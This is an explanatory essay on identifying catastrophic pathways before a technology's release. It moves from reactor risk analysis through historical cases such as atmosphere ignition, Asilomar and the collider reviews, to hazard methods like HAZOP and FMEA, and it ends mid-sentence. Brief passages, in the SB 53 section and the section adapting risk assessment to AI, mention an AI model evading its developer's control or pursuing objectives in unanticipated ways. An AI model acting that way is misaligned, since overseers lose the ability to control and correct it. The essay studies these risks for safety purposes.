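# How catastrophic pathways from new technologies are identified before release

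## What does it mean to identify a catastrophic pathway before release?

Identifying catastrophic pathways is a branch of risk analysis. It means trying to work out, before a new technology goes into use, how it could lead to very large harm, such as a major accident, a war, mass death or, at the extreme, human extinction. Most of the methods come from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Researchers, companies and regulators are now adapting them to advanced artificial intelligence, but have not settled how. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

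A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. *Harm* is damage, such as deaths, injuries or contaminated land. A *pathway* is the chain of events and conditions that leads from a hazard to harm.

A reactor accident shows all three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) traced how accidents at the country's nuclear power plants could unfold. The hazard is the radioactive material that builds up in uranium fuel as atoms split. This material keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the fuel still needs cooling. If a pipe breaks, the cooling water, which is at 50 to 100 times the pressure in a car tyre, turns to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops and the heat drops to a few percent of its normal level, but that is still enough to melt the fuel, at about 5,000°F, unless an emergency system cools the core. If that system also fails, the core melts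 and radioactive material fills the containment building. Most probably, the molten mass eventually melts through the concrete floor and the soil traps most of what gets out. Less probably, pressure bursts the building and a radioactive cloud escapes. The harm then depends on the wind and on how many people live under the cloud.

The same hazard, and possibly the same broken pipe, can lead to very different death tolls depending on those later steps. The NRC estimated that the chance of a core melt was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and that such a melt would most likely cause less than one death. It also calculated the outcomes of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The worst would kill 3,300 people and had a probability of about one in a billion.

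The NRC still divides its analyses at these points. Its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels of analysis. Level 1 extends to core damage, Level 2 to a release of radioactivity, and Level 3 to injuries and contaminated land. The NRC regards Level 1 results as fairly certain and Level 3 results as the least precise.

In the reactor example, nobody intends a meltdown. When someone might intend harm, analysts write a *threat model*, which describes who or what could cause the harm, by what means and through which pathway. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) usually expect a threat model to include an adversary who intends harm, but they note that some sources also use the term for accidents.

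### The three questions

The definition of risk behind most of this work comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, they argued, is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would follow if it did? Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set:

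*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

A scenario here is a pathway or, more exactly, a category of pathways, since "pipe break" covers breaks of every size.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk with a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of that much or worse. For a single reactor, the NRC estimated the probability per year as one in 3 million for ten or more deaths, one in 10 million for 100 or more, and one in 100 million for 1,000 or more. Kaplan and Garrick thought the common shorthand for risk, "probability times consequence", was misleading. It gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as for the certainty of one death, though hardly anyone would treat them alike. Such an average hides the far end of the curve, which anyone worried about catastrophe needs to see.

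*Hazard identification*, the systematic search for hazards and pathways, answers the first question, and *risk estimation* answers the other two. The search has to come first, so *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) has the analyst begin by generating a set of failure scenarios as complete as knowledge allows. One reason is that the analyst must know how events are connected to calculate the probability that both happen, which is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Suppose that a pipe breaks in one year out of a thousand and that the emergency pumps fail one time in a thousand. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in a million years. If pipes usually break because of earthquakes that also wreck the pumps, the figure is closer to once in a thousand years, and an analyst who has not identified the earthquake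 pathway will miscalculate it.

Leaving a pathway off the list of scenarios in effect treats it as impossible. To address this, Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra category for scenarios nobody has thought of, with a probability inferred from the fact that none has yet occurred. This estimates the probability of these scenarios but doesn't show engineers what to fix, and for a technology with no operating history, the absence of accidents is weak evidence. Listing a pathway can be useful even before anyone quantifies its risk. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

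### Searching forwards and backwards

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, calls finding scenarios "part science and a large part art". He begins with a clear description of the system working as planned. Every accident is a departure from that plan, and it starts with an *initiating event* such as a broken pipe. The analyst can search forwards from that event, asking what could happen next and drawing a branch for each answer, which produces an event tree. The analyst can also start from an end state and search backwards for what would have to happen to cause it, which produces a fault tree.

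Searching backwards suits a reactor unusually well because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel. An analyst who has listed the ways to melt the fuel has therefore covered most of what matters. AI has no such bottleneck. Touzet and colleagues sketch a forward search that starts with the release of a model able to write very convincing phishing messages. They then ask whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether critical infrastructure suffers. The possible outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. A forward search is only as good as its list of starting points, and a general-purpose system has a great many. Working backwards from the power failure avoids that difficulty, but finds only the routes to outcomes that somebody thought to name.

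It makes sense to use both directions together, and Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that does so, tracing forwards from a system's characteristics and backwards from the areas of life it could damage. They also warn that the classical methods assume analysts can broadly specify failures in advance, an assumption that fits open-ended AI systems poorly.

Kaplan also recommended a technique from a Russian theory of invention. Instead of asking "what can go wrong?", its users ask "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" This turns the search for failures into a design problem, which is also how an attacker would approach it.

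### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Writers on AI commonly sort its dangers into *misuse*, in which people use a system to do harm, and *accidents*, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step of the causal chain. They added *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and relations among actors. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one prominent reading this helped to cause the First World War and to widen it, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

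The comparable AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI allowed one state to track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them, the threatened state would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. A resulting war might not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it is.

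The categories overlap in practice. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A search limited to faulty sensors would have missed this pathway.

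Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Such risks are difficult to identify by examining a single product before release, because the pathway depends on later decisions by other companies and governments, which can't be observed by testing the product alone.

### Capabilities, pathways and safety cases

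An AI model's ability to find flaws in software is a hazard in the same way as the fuel in a reactor. Touzet and colleagues put it briefly: capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". Kaplan and Garrick's own illustration was the ocean, which is a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*. For an AI model, the place of the boat is taken by everything that stands between the ability and the damage, including who has access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues cite a simple formula from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025):

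P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

A *capability test*, in which evaluators set a model tasks and score the results, provides evidence about the first factor. A high score does not settle the other two. But if a low score means the model truly cannot perform a necessary step, that pathway is closed whatever an attacker wants. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. They concede that testers are unlikely to think of every strategy a user might try, which weakens the argument.

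A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the version Clymer and colleagues propose, developers describe the system and its setting, list the unacceptable outcomes, and justify their assumptions about the setting. They then divide the system into parts and argue that neither the parts nor their interactions are likely to cause one of those outcomes. The estimated probability of catastrophe must fall below a threshold, such as 0.1% over the period of use.

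Touzet and colleagues object to treating a safety case as a search for pathways. They argue that developers writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence that would support a claim of safety, whereas a pathway analyst looks for every important route to harm, and that a persuasive argument can hide routes nobody examined. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, since two of the steps in Clymer and colleagues' scheme require developers to identify ways their systems could cause the listed outcomes. But the developers are still arguing for a conclusion, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" so that evaluators can weigh both, as at a trial. A pathway analysis can be used as evidence in either document.

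### What counts as catastrophic, and as "before release"

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The threshold of 50 people is a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill, summarised in an analysis for the California State Assembly, set it at 100.

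Either number is tiny beside the worst outcomes under discussion. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and human extinction would kill about 8 billion, some 160 million times the threshold in the law. Methods that work at one end of this range may not work at the other. For accidents that kill dozens, analysts can often consult records of similar events, as the NRC did for fires and air crashes, but no such record exists for extinction. The pathways differ too. A world war requires a long series of decisions by governments reacting to one another, which the law's phrase "single incident" describes poorly. The deterrence pathway could fall outside the law's definition entirely, because it doesn't require an AI model to do any of the listed things. Clymer and colleagues add that worse outcomes call for lower thresholds of acceptable probability, which means that the strongest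 evidence is needed for the outcomes with which people have the least experience.

"Release" also needs defining, because a developer can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, other than one who receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. It covers the risks from use inside the company, or *internal deployment*, in separate provisions. Clymer and colleagues include internal deployment among the decisions that a safety case should justify, and mention the use of powerful AI to automate machine-learning research. Reactor fuel accumulates its dangerous radioactivity only in operation, so engineers can analyse a new plant on paper before the main hazard exists. But an AI model has its capabilities by the time training ends, so an analysis that waits for the public launch comes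 too late for any pathway that begins inside the company.

Whenever the analysis is done, the analyst works under *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning incomplete knowledge of the system itself. Paté-Cornell gives the example of a die. If it is known to be fair, the odds of each face are one in six and the only uncertainty is *aleatory*, meaning the chance involved in the next throw. If the die may be loaded, the odds are unknown too, and this epistemic uncertainty can be reduced by repeated throws. In 1975 the NRC could draw on about 50 operating plants and some 200 reactor-years of experience, while the developer of an unreleased AI model has hardly any record of its use. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers also can't work out the odds from the design, because training determines a model's internal structure and nobody has a full blueprint of its logic. Jackson and colleagues observe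 that experts disagree about the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Epistemic uncertainty affected even the reactor study, whose summary acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every accident sequence that contributes to the risk.

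## What did earlier attempts to rule out catastrophe in advance find?

The NRC set out to measure a risk that it knew existed. Scientists have occasionally tried the harder task of showing, before an experiment, that it cannot cause a catastrophe. Physicists attempted this for the first nuclear explosions and later for two particle colliders. Biologists faced a similar problem when genetic engineering began, and now face it with a kind of organism that nobody has yet made.

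### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the surrounding air enough to make atomic nuclei in it fuse, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The energy released by fusion could then heat the next layer of air and make its nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

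Teller worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski, and they apparently wrote a report in 1943 that remains unpublished. People now cite LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so it may not match the reasoning the wartime project relied on.

The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei with how fast it would lose energy as fast-moving electrons radiated it away. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss, so they calculated a "safety factor", the loss divided by the gain, which had to stay above one. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for instance by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react.

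Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter and fell below three at the most extreme temperatures they considered, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air that far. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still saw a remote chance that a more complicated form of burning could sustain itself, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental data behind it. They also mentioned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

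LA-602 doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. A famous estimate comes from Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, who reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have halted the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a number in LA-602. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the wartime analysis, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

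The conclusion itself has held up. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated the conditions for a spreading nuclear reaction and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one. The oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, plus a 20-million-megaton explosion to start the reaction.

### Castle Bravo

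Los Alamos was less successful at the more ordinary task of predicting a bomb's yield. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about twice what its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours, forced evacuations and overexposed some 665 islanders to radiation.

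In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), reject the usual explanation that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the bomb's fuel. When the laboratory simulated the test with modern codes, the reaction added little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. The usual explanation was plausible because physicists raised their estimate of how often the reaction occurs by a factor of more than six between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere in the pre-test calculations, perhaps in how they modelled materials under extreme conditions, but doubt that anyone will ever fully establish the cause.

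The correction affects the lesson to draw from Bravo. A more thorough search might have found a missing reaction, but it would not have helped if the designers modelled familiar processes inaccurately.

Bravo's designers also had a harder task than Konopinski and his co-authors, because they had to predict the actual yield and so needed accurate values for the unknowns. Konopinski and his co-authors only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could assume the most dangerous value for every unknown.

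### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In June 1971, Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to ask why he planned to put DNA from an animal virus into a common bacterium. Berg dismissed Pollack's concern, then discussed it with colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

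In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. That evaluation took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. There were 155 participants, including 21 from the news media, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Groups of specialists had drafted papers beforehand. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes three such groups, which were asked to identify possible hazards and gather evidence about them. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and in the final session the participants debated each section and voted by show of hands.

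The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into four grades and matched each with a level of containment:

| Grade | What the scientists expected | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards they could assess accurately and thought slight | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice |
| Low | New organisms, but no appreciable change in ecological behaviour or ability to cause disease | Restricted access; safety cabinets for some procedures |
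| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Negative air pressure; host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste; rigorously tested hosts |

They wanted scientists to defer a further group of experiments altogether, because they considered them too dangerous for any containment then available.

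The organisers acknowledged that these grades were judgements. They called them interim and wrote that accurate estimates were hard to obtain because nobody knew how likely the expected dangers were to materialise. Containment partly made up for this ignorance, because a sealed laboratory can block a pathway that nobody has thought of if it begins with an accidental escape.

It does much less against someone who takes an organism out on purpose, and critics have focused on that omission. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and campaigner against biological weapons, was absent, and thinks he would have improved the participants' understanding of that threat. Governments were dealing with weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

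Another complaint is that the organisers of Asilomar gave too little attention to ethics. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the students argued until midnight about whether anyone should do such work, though Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Many members of the public associated the research with altering human beings, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. The organisers scheduled a session on ethical and legal concerns at Asilomar, but their recommendations were about containment.

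The conference allowed most of the research to resume. In the half-century since, nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how good the grading was, because the precautions may have worked or most of the organisms may never have been very dangerous. The organisers anticipated the second possibility, writing that experience might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less probable than they suspected.

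### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei into each other at close to the speed of light. In a letter published in *Scientific American*, a reader asked whether the collider might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He then co-wrote the laboratory's safety review with three others.

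*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three ways the collider might cause a catastrophe. It might make a black hole that swallowed surrounding matter. If empty space, which physicists call the vacuum, is only temporarily stable, the collider might set off a change in it that spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in particles called strange quarks, which could absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

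They dismissed black holes on theoretical grounds, because gravity between the colliding particles would be at least 10²² times too weak. For the vacuum they also had evidence from cosmic rays, the fast particles that fly through space and sometimes collide. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions destroyed the vacuum, the chance that the collider would do so is at most about

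2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, were harder to rule out. They could cause a disaster only if four things were true: strange matter was stable in bulk, strangelets lasted long enough to do harm, their stable form carried a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, and compared making a strangelet in such a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace.

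They also looked for evidence on the Moon. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its iron-rich surface directly, and a dangerous strangelet would have converted the Moon long ago. Over the Moon's lifetime, iron nuclei have hit iron there at RHIC's energies about 2 × 10²² times. Dividing as before gives a limit of about 10⁻¹¹. But a cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so any strangelet it creates moves fast and may break up in the lunar soil. A strangelet created by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to survive. Allowing for this difference weakened the limit about a millionfold, to 10⁻⁵. If strangelets formed only in collisions between gold nuclei, the Moon provided no useful limit.

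Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap with evidence from supernovae. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space, where some of the strangelets produced would move slowly enough to survive, drift into new stars and make them explode. They used the number of supernovae astronomers see to derive an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk over ten years of operation, and declared RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

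Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out a gap in this argument too. Strangelets lasting anywhere from a millionth of a second to a million years might decay before reaching a star, yet live long enough on Earth to cause a disaster. He found the hypotheses behind both limits reasonable, but objected that nobody had shown them to be as certain as the limits required. For example, an argument with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong does not establish that the chance of disaster is only one in a million.

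### Kent's critique of the bounds

In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the reviewers described a limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspected in his 2003 paper that they had misread what the Moon's survival proved. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, then on the reviewers' most cautious assumptions cosmic rays would by now have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a high risk but almost no evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

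Kent then multiplied the upper limits on the probability of catastrophe by the world population of six billion. The supernova limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven review allows up to 60,000. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders. De Rujula called this multiplication "absurd". Kent justified it by arguing that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain.

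The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit, not a forecast, because a *bound* means only that the risk is no higher than a certain figure. Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. He argued that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. He calculated that the risk of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year to be consistent with British policy on radioactive waste, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. He acknowledged that these thresholds ignored the benefits of research, which some people might think justified a higher risk.

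After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases, disclaimed any view on what risk was acceptable and based their case on theory. This position may have been sound, but Kent objected that Brookhaven had publicised a different one. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He wanted society to agree acceptable limits in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. His earlier paper had also recommended appointing a separate team to attack the case for safety.

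### The Large Hadron Collider

The argument about black holes had to change for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN. Some theories propose extra dimensions of space that make gravity strong at tiny distances, which might allow the LHC to make microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how a CERN group argued in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. Most physicists believe this process occurs, but nobody had observed it directly.

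In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, commissioned by CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) considered the same three dangers as the RHIC review, plus magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might break up ordinary matter. They calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth. Speed again complicated the comparison, because a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the planet, while a slow one made at the LHC could stay. They argued that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun at any speed. A neutral one might not, but it would stop inside a white dwarf or neutron star, which is far denser. If such black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers still see old ones.

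Ellis and colleagues could also check the strangelet argument against results from RHIC. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei. This supported using lunar iron as a substitute for gold, an assumption Kent had questioned. The speeds of the particles also supported the earlier reviewers' assumptions. These results tested the analysis better than the colliders' safety record does, because both colliders would probably have run without disaster even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

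Four of the five LHC reviewers worked in CERN's own theory division. In 2010 one of them, John Ellis, told *Physics World* that there had been no scientific motivation for the reviews and called them a "foregone conclusion". Kent had used the same phrase seven years earlier to criticise analysts who set out to justify a decision already made. Ellis may have meant only that the physics was clear, but a review is less useful as a check if the reviewers cannot imagine reaching the opposite conclusion.

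### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life generally uses only one form of each. "Mirror life" would be an organism built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that making one could endanger existing life. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that there were 38 of them and that the international scientific community has since taken up the subject.

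The scientists had no mirror organism to test, so they had to infer what one might do from research on existing life and on mirror-image molecules. Their warning has met little opposition. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the sentiment in its title. Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026.

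Reaching agreement has been easier than finding a means of prevention. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become feasible were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research in June 2026. It is difficult to decide which research to restrict. Researchers can study mirror-image molecules, which could lead to better medicines, without making an organism, but the same work might bring mirror life closer.

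The warning about mirror organisms came at a better time than those in the other cases, because the organisms do not exist and nobody has an expensive machine waiting to be switched on. The timing also means that the assessment may never be decisively tested, because if the warning stops people from making a mirror organism, nobody will find out whether it would have been as dangerous as the scientists feared.

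### How much natural evidence helped

Evidence from nature was most useful where natural events closely matched the experiment. For vacuum decay, they matched so well that the limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ satisfies even Kent's strictest threshold, with little help from theory. The match was poorer for strangelets, because the Moon has iron rather than the gold used in the collider, and its collisions produce faster debris. Depending on how much those differences matter, the lunar evidence gives anything from a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to no limit at all, so the reviewers relied on theory.

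Konopinski and his co-authors did not need natural evidence, because they understood the relevant physics well enough to make pessimistic assumptions about the unknowns and still get a clear answer. Biologists at Asilomar could not calculate the risk this way, but they did use nature as a rough guide. They graded experiments as minimal risk if the organisms involved were already known to exchange genes in the wild, and required stricter containment for combinations that do not ordinarily occur. Mirror life has no known natural example, and no equation would settle whether it is dangerous, so the scientists' case against building it rests on judgement. That makes their case less certain than the one for the colliders' safety, but declining to build an organism also requires less proof than going ahead.

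Even the best evidence from nature, such as records of cosmic rays or lunar rock, can put a limit only on the risk from physical processes, not on the risk from what people do with a technology. In October 1945 Edward Teller wrote to his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the danger of such a weapon lay in human behaviour.

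## How is a list of hazards drawn up, and can it be shown to be complete?

The physicists who reviewed the particle colliders had only three or four dangers to consider. A chemical plant or a reactor can go wrong in hundreds of ways, so engineers use set procedures to list its hazards. In most of these procedures, they divide the system into pieces and ask the same questions about each one.

### Working through a design

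Engineers can begin a *preliminary hazard analysis* when they have only an outline design. They list everything in the system that could do damage, such as stored heat, high pressure or poisonous material. For each item they write down what might release it, whom it could reach and how serious the result would be. They then rank the entries roughly and decide which need closer study. For a reactor, the radioactive fuel would be at the top of the list even before the piping had been designed. Changing a design is cheap at this stage, but the engineers can list only the hazards they already recognise.

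Chemical engineers developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, for designs that are further along. A team of people with different specialisms divides the drawings into sections, such as a single pipe or tank, and agrees what each section is supposed to do. The team then takes each quantity that matters there, such as flow, temperature or pressure, and combines it with a fixed set of guide words to generate possible departures from the plan. Here are the usual seven, applied to the flow of water through a reactor's cooling pipe:

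| Guide word | Possible departure |
|---|---|
| No | No water reaches the core |
| More | Water flows too fast |
| Less | Water flows too slowly |
| Reverse | Water flows back towards the pump |
| As well as | Water carries debris with it |
| Part of | Water arrives without a chemical that should be dissolved in it |
| Other than | Some other fluid flows through the pipe |

The team discusses every combination that makes physical sense. For "no flow", it might record a burst pipe, a closed valve and a failed pump as causes, overheated fuel as the consequence, and the emergency cooling system as the safeguard. If the safeguard looks inadequate, someone takes responsibility for improving it. The guide words make people consider departures they might otherwise have dismissed, such as water flowing backwards.

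A HAZOP can be complete in a limited sense. If a plant has 20 sections and the team applies seven guide words to five quantities in each, there are 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 combinations. An inspector can check that the team considered all of them, but not that it thought of every cause of "no flow" or that five quantities were enough.

*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, starts from the parts of a system. For each part, analysts write down the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, its likely cause and how anyone would notice. In a common version, they then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often they expect it) and for detection, where a high score means that the failure is hard to catch in time. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

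Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Analysts might score an emergency pump's failure to start as 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection. Multiplied together, these give 108 out of a possible 1,000. The analysts would normally deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

Multiplying the scores can push a catastrophe down the list. A failure that would destroy the plant but rarely happens might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, while a minor fault that happens every week might score 2 × 9 × 3 = 54. Kaplan and Garrick's complaint about "probability times consequence" applies here too. The scores are also only rankings, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. A careful team therefore looks at every failure with a top severity score, whatever its priority number.

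Both methods lead people to consider failures one at a time. A team that lists a broken pipe on one row and a failed pump on another may overlook the earthquake that would cause both.

Researchers have tried all three methods on AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) mentions adaptations of preliminary hazard analysis by Khlaaf and colleagues, of HAZOP by Zendel and colleagues, and of FMEA by two other groups. But none of the three is among the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett selected for companies trying to build AI that matches human abilities. They gave priority to methods that can handle complex interactions between events, and left out methods first developed to assess the reliability of hardware, though they thought these might become more relevant later.

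*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a power grid. An analyst can draw the grid's generators, transformers and breakers, see how they connect, and combine their failure rates. Nobody can yet analyse a modern AI model in this way. Its developers also keep changing it through further training, and it may find ways of meeting its objectives that they never anticipated. The paper says that, for a traditional analyst, this is like modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

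### Checklists and taxonomies

When there is no design to examine, analysts can start from hazards that others have already described. A *checklist* turns past experience into a standard set of questions. Koessler and Schuett see checklists as most useful for routine decisions that many people make separately, since the small risks in those decisions may add up. A checklist is quick and gives consistent results, but it is a poor way to identify kinds of accidents that its writers didn't know about.

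A *taxonomy* sorts hazards into categories. Analysts can derive the categories by reasoning about how harm might arise, or by collecting examples and grouping them. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies, partly because they can help people identify further risks. An analyst who finds nothing under a heading has a reason to look there again, whereas an unsorted list has no headings to check. Kokotajlo and Wei brainstormed a long unsorted list in 2019 of things that might contribute to an existential catastrophe from AI.

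The MIT AI Risk Repository is a large catalogue of potential and observed risks from AI. Jackson and colleagues cite its breadth as evidence that AI risks are much less standardised than those in other industries. They also note that many of its entries overlap, so its size is a poor measure of how much it covers. A long list may describe the same danger several times and still omit others.

The choice of categories also matters, because analysts who sort every danger into misuse or accident have no obvious place for structural risks, such as those posed by the railway timetables of 1914. Adding a heading such as "other" makes a taxonomy logically complete, but it doesn't identify the hazards the analysts have missed.

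### Starting from the characteristics of an AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues think AI developers rely too much on testing for selected dangers, and too often fail to record the assumptions behind their choice. Their alternative adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for reactors. Assessors begin with the characteristics, or *aspects*, of the AI system and its surroundings, and look for hazards connected with each.

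PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* sets out four categories of aspect:

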